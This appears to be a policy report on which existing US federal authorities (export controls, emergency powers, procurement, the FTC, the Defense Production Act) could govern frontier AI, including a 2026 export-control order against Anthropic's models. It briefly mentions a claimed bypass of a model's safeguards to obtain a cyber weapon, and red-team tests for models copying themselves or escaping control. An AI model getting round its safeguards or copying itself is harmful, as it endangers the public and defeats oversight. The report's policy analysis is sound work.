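# Checking what existing law allows before proposing new AI legislation

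## The advice, the argument for it, and how the check is done

In the United States, a federal agency can act only where a law lets it. An existing authority is a power that a law already in force gives the President or an agency. People who work on US policy toward frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are often advised to establish which existing authorities could serve their goal before proposing a federal law, use those where they suffice, and ask Congress for the rest.

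An agency's power normally comes from a statute in which Congress gives it a task and the means to carry it out. The President can steer the agency with an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that needs a basis in statute or the Constitution and that a later President can revoke. The agency affects people outside government mainly by signing contracts with them or by rulemaking, the process by which it issues binding regulations under a statute. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*, the agency publishes a draft rule in the Federal Register, collects public comment and places the final text in the Code of Federal Regulations. An executive order does not expand the powers a statute gives an agency, so if no law lets an agency license AI models, a presidential order to license them does not give it that power.

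The advice differs from the view that Congress should never legislate on AI, because somebody who runs the check may end up either agreeing with that view or proposing a bill. The International Center for Law & Economics leans toward that view. In comments to regulators, it argued that technology-neutral statutes already address most AI-related harms, and that rules aimed at one technology may prohibit useful things while missing real harms. The advice also doesn't mean that the President may do anything. President Trump came near that position on September 14, 2026, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Somebody following the advice would respond to such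 a claim by identifying the specific power, the statute that grants it, and the agency that holds it.

### What Tom Kalil said

The advice reflects the outlook of Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years in the White House, under President Clinton from 1993 to 2001 and President Obama from 2009 to 2017, as he recalls in a passage reprinted by The Living Library. He worked on technology policy throughout. *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is a long interview with him published by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

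Kalil could not compete for recruits on salary, so he described the tools they would have. They could persuade the President to put more money into an area, work with Congress to pass laws, find things that departments could do through executive action, and use the President's convening power, which lets the President or White House staff bring parties together and obtain voluntary commitments from them. Kalil called partisan gridlock a real problem and said that many necessary things require a law. But he disagreed with people who conclude from divided government that nothing gets done, because the government is large and has "no shortage of legal authorities to do things".

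Many of Kalil's visitors could explain why their issue mattered but not what they wanted anyone to do about it. So he asked them to imagine fifteen minutes in the Oval Office with a President willing to call anyone on the planet, or several people at once, and to say whom the President should call and what he should ask them to do. The President can direct people who work in government but can only challenge others to act. In a later column for the Federation of American Scientists, Kalil added the condition that every party must plausibly be willing and able to do its part. He also warned that people with a strong sense of what they can change may push a solution without reasonable evidence that it will work.

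The condition matters most with companies. Wiblin suggested in the interview that chief executives would come to the White House, sound agreeable, and then go home and serve their shareholders. Kalil partly agreed. He had persuaded firms that were poaching one another's technicians to work with training providers instead, which suited all of them. But a firm will refuse a request that would cut its share price by 20 percent, and if the government wants that, he said, "you're going to have to make that a law". Senator Adam Schiff made a similar point about AI seven years later in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation is necessary to require every company to have them.

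The rule about checking existing law first is an extension of Kalil's account; he did not tell anyone to hold back an AI bill. AI safety comes up in the interview as a possible field for research funding. Among his achievements, he lists a statute letting every agency offer prizes of up to $50 million, and he remarks that regulations are easy to reverse. Renaissance Philanthropy, the organization he now heads, comes closer to the rule. It lists "Policy change requires legislation" as a myth and cites an immigration rule that raised use of the O-1 visa by 30 percent. There, an agency changed how it applied a program it already ran, but frontier AI has no comparable program in place.

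Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, focuses instead on new legislation. His IFP essay *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024) discusses permits for clean energy projects, especially long power lines, where he thinks faster administration will not be enough and Congress must change the law. A reform must pass the House and the Senate, where opponents can demand 60 votes, and get past a President who may belong to the other party. It must then survive lawsuits and any resistance from states using their own powers. Stapp found only one stretch since 1981, from July 2009 to February 2010, in which a single party held the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats. He recommends designing laws with these obstacles in mind. Sponsors can attach them to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization act, limit the scope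 for court challenges, and use federal money to win the states' cooperation.

The essay and Kalil's account together show that executive action avoids only some of the obstacles. An agency doesn't need 60 Senate votes, but it still faces lawsuits, and Stapp thinks the fear of them makes agencies act less often.

### Four premises

The argument for looking to existing law first on frontier AI depends on four premises: action is needed soon, Congress is slow, agencies have relevant powers, and using those powers does not make a later law less likely.

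Politicians openly dispute the first premise. When AI companies warned of national security risks in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fear of human extinction overstated and Trump called the issue a hoax, as Roll Call reported. But the premise is weaker than what either man denied, since it requires only that something worth doing has to be done before a statute could take effect. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that industries were already adopting AI, while a new AI agency would take years to fund and staff. The bills of late 2026 would also be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged the strongest of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would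 not take effect for 18 months. In the week of that draft, the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. How binding such a deadline is depends on the power behind it, which the check is meant to establish.

Congress's slowness is easier to document. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models. Senate leaders held eight closed forums on AI and issued a white paper in May 2024. A month later the Center for American Progress (2024), a progressive think tank, still considered a comprehensive law a distant prospect in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a survey it wrote with the group Governing for Impact. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol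 Hill* that by September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on another bill.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on that or on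 the rival measures. A week later, Sanders proposed banning superintelligence outright, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The table sets out the main measures on frontier models.

| Measure and sponsors | What it would do | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original version (Obernolte, Trahan) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced; short of support in September | Roll Call |
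| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI | Sponsors seeking a vote in September | Roll Call |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a kill switch; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Sponsor seeking support in September | Roll Call |
| Sanders bill | Ban superintelligence permanently; create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled September 23 | Barrett |
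| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Create a Commerce Department regulator able to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Under discussion in December | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require federal approval before release of an advanced model | Under discussion in December | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Put government evaluators inside companies; let the Commerce Secretary block releases | Discussion draft in December | Hashim and colleagues |

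On December 4, Hashim and colleagues described the last three as the serious frontier AI bills "on the table" and mentioned none that Congress had enacted. The premise therefore holds for 2023 to 2026. It is less secure as a forecast, because bill texts grew much stronger within three months and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although a hostile President can still veto their bills. In July 2024, Corrigan and colleagues recommended using existing powers "at least in the near term", so it is somewhat awkward that the stopgap has lasted this long.

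The third premise is sound for many uses of AI, but for the development of frontier models it has to be proved power by power. Corrigan and colleagues note that federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector in which companies may deploy AI. Their companion article for the Council on Foreign Relations cites the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must set minimum safety standards for aircraft and their parts whether or not there is AI on board. They concede that some chatbots may not fit neatly within any agency's jurisdiction, and the same problem is larger for frontier models. The FAA can ground an airliner that contains a frontier model, but its aviation powers give it no evident authority over how a developer trains the model or when the developer releases it. That authority would have to come from statutes on trade, emergencies, purchasing and defense production. The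 Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has surveyed these statutes, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on some of them.

The fourth premise gets the least attention and is probably the weakest. Trump's post used existing power as a reason for Congress to stay out, and Johnson preferred to let companies police themselves. An administration with a working program can readily argue that Congress need not act. Some evidence points the other way. Hawley told reporters he was glad the administration was already testing models informally and wanted a statute to "firm it up". Hashim and colleagues read the MONITOR Act as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) recounts an older case, in which a 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of their own AI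 uses and Congress later wrote the requirement into the defense authorization act for 2023. That route combines Kalil's method with Stapp's. But the inventory requirement imposes no costs on companies, and these examples cannot show how many bills died because an executive program had reduced the pressure to pass them. Executive action seems able to lead to a law when its sponsors present it as a first step, but it may displace one if they present it as enough.

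### How to run the check

The CSET report gives the clearest written procedure, aimed at informed non-experts and using commercial aviation as its example. The six steps below set out that procedure, with the report's findings on capacity as a separate step.

1. Fix the goal. Corrigan and colleagues narrowed "transportation" to commercial aviation, and then to two uses of AI, in air traffic control and in the onboard systems of aircraft.
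2. Find the responsible agency, down to the office. Here the path leads from the Department of Transportation to the FAA and, for onboard systems, to its Aircraft Certification Service.
3. Read the statute. Title 49 of the US Code lets the FAA certify aircraft and license pilots. An aircraft without a certificate may not legally fly, so the office that grants certificates has jurisdiction over any AI on board.
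4. Look for limits, including those in the agency's own rules. The FAA's software checks presuppose "repeatable and deterministic results", which AI systems seldom give. In air traffic control the agency also certifies equipment that it helps to develop and operate, a possible conflict of interest.
5. Examine staff and testing capacity. The FAA did not appear to employ the experts it would need. It had earlier outsourced some certification work, and watchdog groups had complained for years that it supervised the contractors poorly. Reliable ways to test an AI system's safety in a given setting were also lacking.
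6. Write down the remaining gap. For onboard systems the authors found no need for additional legal authority, but several regulations and training requirements in need of revision.

An official can run the same steps in reverse, starting from an agency's offices and powers and asking which uses of AI fall under them.

The last step deserves more care than it usually gets, because a gap does not always call for a new regulatory statute. If the FAA has adequate power but its software rules are out of date, it needs to update them through rulemaking. If it lacks engineers, it needs to hire them, which may require an appropriation from Congress but not a new regulatory power. The check leads to a bill of the kind listed above only when no statute covers the conduct in question, or when the agency can make requests but cannot compel compliance.

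For frontier AI, the procedure also needs a different starting point, because "which sector?" has no good answer for a general-purpose model. It is better to start with Kalil's question of who would have to do what. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, aims to have the government test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. By Hawley's account, the administration was doing some of this without the bill, so testing a willing company's model hardly requires a new law. The remaining questions are whether anyone can compel an unwilling company and whether the testing will outlast the officials who favor it. Hawley's stated reason for the bill was the second concern, as he wanted more process "so we know that it's going to be done going forward".

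### Why outsiders do the work

Agencies know their own statutes best, and the White House has asked them for this inventory. President Trump directed them in a 2019 executive order to review their authorities over AI applications, and in November 2020 the White House budget office gave them a template and a May 2021 deadline. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) appeared to be the only agency to respond in detail, and said that response inspired their own survey.

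Elsewhere in the survey they write that only Health and Human Services (HHS) complied, which is too strong. Lawrence and colleagues searched the websites of 41 agencies that the order probably covered and found five plans by November 2022. HHS had listed 11 statutes, more than 32 active collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency had also given some detail. The US Agency for International Development had identified no statutory authority, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The other 36 agencies had posted no plan, including Commerce, Homeland Security and Transportation, the FAA's parent department. In its aviation study, CSET, working from outside the department, therefore did some of the work that Transportation had not published.

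Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor response to thin staffing, weak leadership and vague instructions; the budget office never specified which agencies had to reply. This is consistent with what Kalil told Wiblin, that announcing a policy is perhaps a third of the work and that some agencies do as little as they can get away with to comply with a presidential order.

The outside surveys also have limits. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact made more than 80 recommendations, but covered only a sample of bodies: the White House and its budget office, the Departments of Labor and Education, and the housing and financial regulators. Most of these bodies oversee people who use AI, not companies that build frontier models. The two groups still considered new legislation necessary. They also did not analyze the litigation risk of each recommendation, which they considered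 essential before any agency acted on one.

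## What export controls, emergency powers, purchasing and persuasion allow

The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* is the fullest survey of federal powers over frontier models. It starts from the goal of a complete oversight system, in which the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of models, and license the models' release. It then searches federal law for anything that could supply part of that system. The memo concludes that the full system would almost certainly need new legislation, and that a President should very rarely create a licensing program of that size without Congress.

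The memo has eleven sections, ordered by how much each power could contribute and how likely officials were to use it. It does not estimate the odds of winning in court, because they depend too heavily on how an agency would use each power. The first section covers the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct, fund and survey private industry for the national defense. Export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal money and consumer protection law follow, and later sections cover remote candidates such as the Atomic Energy Act. The list deliberately includes too much rather than too little. For example, it includes section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the President in an emergency to close any device that emits radiation at certain frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. On a broad reading that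 might cover most data centers, but no President has ever used the section.

### Export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government license before they send certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign destinations or users. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main controls, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a control list of more than 3,000 items and a separate list of companies and individuals that exporters need a license to supply. An exporter also needs a license for any item, listed or not, if it has reason to suspect that the item will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as an export.

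BIS can act quickly by skipping rulemaking and sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a license. On August 26, 2022, it sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia covering certain chips bound for China and Russia, because it saw a risk of military use. It sent Nvidia more such letters in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). BIS can also issue formal rules quickly. After it restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and exported them as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS prohibited exports of those to China as well, and waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit, she would control it "the very next day".

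Existing authority has therefore done more on chips than on any other part of frontier AI, although its coverage was still incomplete in 2026. In August, the Institute for Progress called on Congress and BIS to close gaps in the chip controls, and on BIS to track where US chips are sold. The appeal to Congress suggests that BIS may not be able to close every gap alone. The controls also apply only to chips that go abroad or to foreign users, so an American developer that trains a model in the US on chips it bought there needs no export license for them.

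Controls on the models themselves have a shorter history. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to many countries and put model weights on the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that the administration was not enforcing the controls on models. Either way, a year later no enforced rule required a license to send a model's weights abroad.

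A new rule on weights would not cover models that anyone can download, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without limits on further distribution. BIS could try to narrow the exemption, but the First Amendment is an obstacle. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech before it took place. The Institute for Law & AI thought that the government might have a better case on weights, because they instruct a computer and humans cannot read them. It also pointed to a rule that forbids Americans to "support" foreign weapons programs without a license. That rule regulates conduct, so it might in some circumstances cover giving access to an open model.

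### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The memo's author expected new uses of export controls on AI "in the near future". One came two years later, on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company then needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person worldwide, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

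According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

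Whether the order was lawful depends on what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses a model. Rozenshtein argued that the weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed to fix the problem. The model's answers are a less certain case. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the disputed point. Access alone is the hardest to bring under the law, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House had passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote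 Access Security Act, that would extend them to remote use of controlled technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Bloomberg had by then published the letter, in which Commerce restricted foreign nationals of every country but relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. For users inside the United States, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic "released" technology to them, and BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories use a model's replies to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in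 the United States as an export. The essay also calls the exemption for published software a plausible defense for Anthropic. That argument seems weaker, because the exemption suits a model that anyone may copy better than one that stays on its developer's servers.

Commerce got results without settling any of this. On June 26 it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license, and by then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it dropped the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not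 require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Export controls were poorly suited to their purpose. If the models were dangerous, they were also dangerous when Americans used them, but export law gave Commerce no authority over American users. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company with reliable nationality checks could have kept serving them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the government was singling out a company that the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk in February. It also observed that an administration unwilling to consider broader safety rules may only be able to issue private, one-off directives.

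### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must concern a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that originates wholly or substantially outside the United States. These conditions have not constrained Presidents much. According to the Institute for Law & AI, IEEPA was the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies that Presidents declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

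President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act to find out who was renting computing power, relying on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out the order. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, ensure that foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign transaction that could allow someone to train an advanced model usable for malicious cyber activity. The rule addressed a weakness in the chip controls, since a foreign developer who cannot buy an American chip may still be able to rent one through the cloud.

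In theory a President could go further. The memo suggested that American developers could be required to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to meet security requirements before selling in the United States. One obstacle is that IEEPA exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that includes model weights. Partly for that reason, Harvard Law Review judged IEEPA an even weaker basis than export law for the order against Anthropic. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services under its IEEPA sanctions on Russia, but it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A firmer limit is that IEEPA requires a foreign link, and when an American company sells an AI model to an American customer, there is normally no foreign party for the President to regulate.

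### Purchasing and consumer protection

The government can also set procurement conditions, which are terms in its purchase contracts that bind only the firms that accept them. It can do this even when no foreign party is involved. The Procurement Act lets the President set purchasing policy, and courts generally uphold his conditions if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to the act's purpose of economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI considered this test lenient and expected that an order putting safety terms into all AI-related federal contracts would pass it.

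Agencies already regulate through contracts in other fields. Federal purchasing rules, for example, require contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners to include detailed reporting duties on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A similar clause could forbid contractors to release a sufficiently advanced AI model until a review has found it safe. Agencies would find it harder to attach such conditions to grants, because that power belongs primarily to Congress.

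A company can escape such terms by refusing federal money. The memo proposed to narrow this gap by forbidding contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions, a novel and aggressive step that it said courts would probably accept. The option to refuse also limits how much the government can ask for. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, compared a purchasing scheme with security standards set by a new law. Under the purchasing scheme, developers would have to adopt secure practices and undergo outside audits to sell to federal agencies, and the government could withdraw its approval if they lapsed. The report rated this scheme "medium" for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance, and rated the new law "high" for both. It warned that overly strict requirements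 could deter developers from taking part, the same limit that Kalil saw in White House requests.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a company's consent by suing over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used this power to develop data security rules case by case. Most of the companies it sued settled, agreeing to specific security practices and outside audits, and some had to delete models developed from illegally collected data. The FTC could try the same approach with a developer that releases a model carelessly. It can also demand confidential business information for industry studies without alleging wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI nonetheless considered the FTC unlikely to take on licensing.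 The agency's experience is in protecting consumers, which is quite different from preventing the development of weapons.

### Voluntary commitments

The government needs no statute to convene companies and ask them for commitments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023 and issued his executive order in October. The companies had promised, among other things, to test their models before release. The order then used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their test results, which made part of the voluntary arrangement mandatory.

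Government testing of AI models has stayed voluntary. The Biden administration set it up, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, has continued it under Trump. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes agreements under which CAISI evaluates major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* described both the White House commitments and these evaluations as existing building blocks of a federal safety system. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a system that builds on what it already does.

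CAISI's agreements do not give it the power to stop a release. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, treats creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings as separate problems. After June 2026, evaluation and authority were harder to separate in practice, because a developer that declined a voluntary test knew that Commerce might send it a letter. HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the government's pre-release reviews still were. The Center for American Progress described the President's control over releases as effectively a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress.

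### From goal to statute: special compute zones

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed combining several existing powers to get very large AI data centers built in the United States and to protect the models inside them from foreign theft. A single training cluster may need 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear plants, while a new transmission line takes ten years on average. The institute saw a market failure in security, because developers are racing one another and one that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind.

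The Institute for Progress proposed "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants if AI companies committed to much stronger security. The offer is attractive because these companies are shorter of time than of money. The institute estimated that a year's electricity for an AI chip cost only about 5 percent as much as a year's share of the cost of the chip and its data center. It also named the legal powers the government could use.

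| Need | Existing power | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment | DPA, Title I | Move chosen contracts to the front of the queue |
| Faster permits tied to better security | DPA, Title III | Lend to projects and attach security terms |
| Shorter environmental reviews | Emergency and classified-information provisions under the National Environmental Policy Act | Speed up or adapt the usual review |
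| Relief from wildlife rules | National security exemption in the Endangered Species Act | Exempt a project |
| Quick approval of routine steps | Categorical exclusions, which spare whole classes of action a full review | Let agencies adopt one another's exclusions, as a 2023 law allows |

No authority in the table lets an agency order a developer to protect its weights. The security commitments would come from agreements, so a company that could find land and power without federal help could decline them.

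President Biden issued an order in January 2025 that opened federal land to AI data centers and set some security requirements. The Institute for Progress thought those requirements were too weak and objected that the order required clean energy and lacked a full plan for permits. In July 2025 President Trump adopted much of the building half of the proposal. His executive order on data center permits told agencies to use categorical exclusions and offered federal sites and financial support. It also revoked Biden's order, including its security requirements.

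Work on security resumed later and separately. In a June 2026 memo, the president told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Two months later, the Institute for Progress was still recommending that federal bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. The order matters for a scheme of this kind because a government that has already granted the permits has less left to bargain with.

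Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on November 30, that the security of frontier laboratories is a national security responsibility and that Washington should stop treating it as a private business decision. The compute zones, by contrast, would make security a sensible commercial decision for each company.

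How far a President can act on that view without Congress depends on the measure. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* points out that national security agencies can already share intelligence about cyber threats with AI companies. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that existing law is also enough to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Mitch and colleagues' scheme, however, relies on new legislation to set a security standard for every high-risk developer, including those that don't sell to the government. Some of the difficulty is technical rather than legal. CSET warns that it could take years to develop even the option of protecting some weights against state-level hackers, because so many untrusted users are running the models at the same time.

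## The Defense Production Act as the hardest test

The Defense Production Act lets the President give orders to an American company about its business at home. Unlike export controls and emergency powers, it does not require a foreign party, and unlike purchasing terms, it does not require the seller's agreement. Two administrations have turned to it over frontier AI. President Biden used it in 2023 to demand safety information from developers, and the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to use it to make one developer drop its safety restrictions.

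### What the Act contains

Congress passed the Act with seven titles and has since let four lapse. Every remaining power has to serve the "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has widened several times. *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes the current definition, which covers military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but does not mention AI.

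Title I contains the act's powers to compel companies. The priorities power lets the government put a chosen contract ahead of a company's other work. Commerce Department rules rate these contracts DO or DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used this power to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies sooner. The broader allocation power lets the President distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. The Institute for Law & AI described how the government could use Title I as a partial licensing system, by allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its requirements or by ordering companies that don't to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute thought this unlikely because recent administrations had been reluctant to use Title I fully.

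Title III lets the government finance production through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchases. The President must personally determine that the product is essential to the national defense and that Title III is the cheapest and quickest way to fill the shortfall. In April 2020 the Pentagon used Title III to award $133 million for making N95 masks. The government could attach safety terms to similar awards for AI hardware, but its influence would depend on how much Congress had appropriated for Title III.

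Title VII contains several other powers. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Section 708 protects competitors from antitrust liability when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. Section 703 lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more, which could help with the shortage of technical staff that a check of existing law often reveals.

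### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. According to Morrison Foerster, developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until the government issued testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they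 had.

The order set provisional thresholds for both duties. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about 1/318 of the general threshold. An administration official said the government had chosen a level that would exclude existing models but probably cover the next generation.

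A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Morrison Foerster converted this into chips using Nvidia's peak figure for one H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips

The firm rounded this to 50,000. Nvidia's figure is based on a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without it, the chip is about half as fast, so the threshold is roughly 100,000 chips. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days, though real training runs are slower. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had done when it redesigned its chips for China.

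The duty took effect quickly. Three months after the order, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that developers would begin sending the government their test results. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the Commerce Department had announced the requirement on social media but had published no details and proposed no rule. In September 2024 the department's export control bureau, BIS, proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports. BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

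No court ruled on whether section 705 supported the duty. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, objected that AI was not a national emergency, and other critics said the Act concerns production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI called both arguments legally dubious. Rounds's objection conflicts with the Act's own statement of policy, which refers to defense needs in peacetime as well as emergencies.

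Mehra (2025) made a more careful case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Section 705 lets the President demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act. Mehra argued that the Act exists to secure supplies for the national defense, so the President may ask only for information that serves this purpose. But AI was not in short supply, and the order's stated concerns included discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress gave away a power of great economic or political significance without saying so clearly.

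Part of this argument does not apply to the reports required under section 4.2, which dealt mainly with security, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of weights. Discrimination and lost jobs were among the order's general concerns. Section 705 also allows the President to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, a clause Mehra quotes but does not pursue. She also accepts that courts would probably defer to a President who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her objection is therefore largely to the order's reasons, which a President could restate.

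The Institute for Law & AI had a different concern, which seems harder to answer. The 2023 order required reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date, which the institute considered unusual in peacetime and a possible case of executive overreach. BIS has mostly used section 705 for surveys that describe an industry at one moment, and it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The institute also noted that President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that even peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses.

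Even after a victory in court, the government could have used Section 705 to find out that a model is dangerous but not to delay its release. An official who wanted to delay a release under the DPA would have to try Title I.

### The threat against Anthropic

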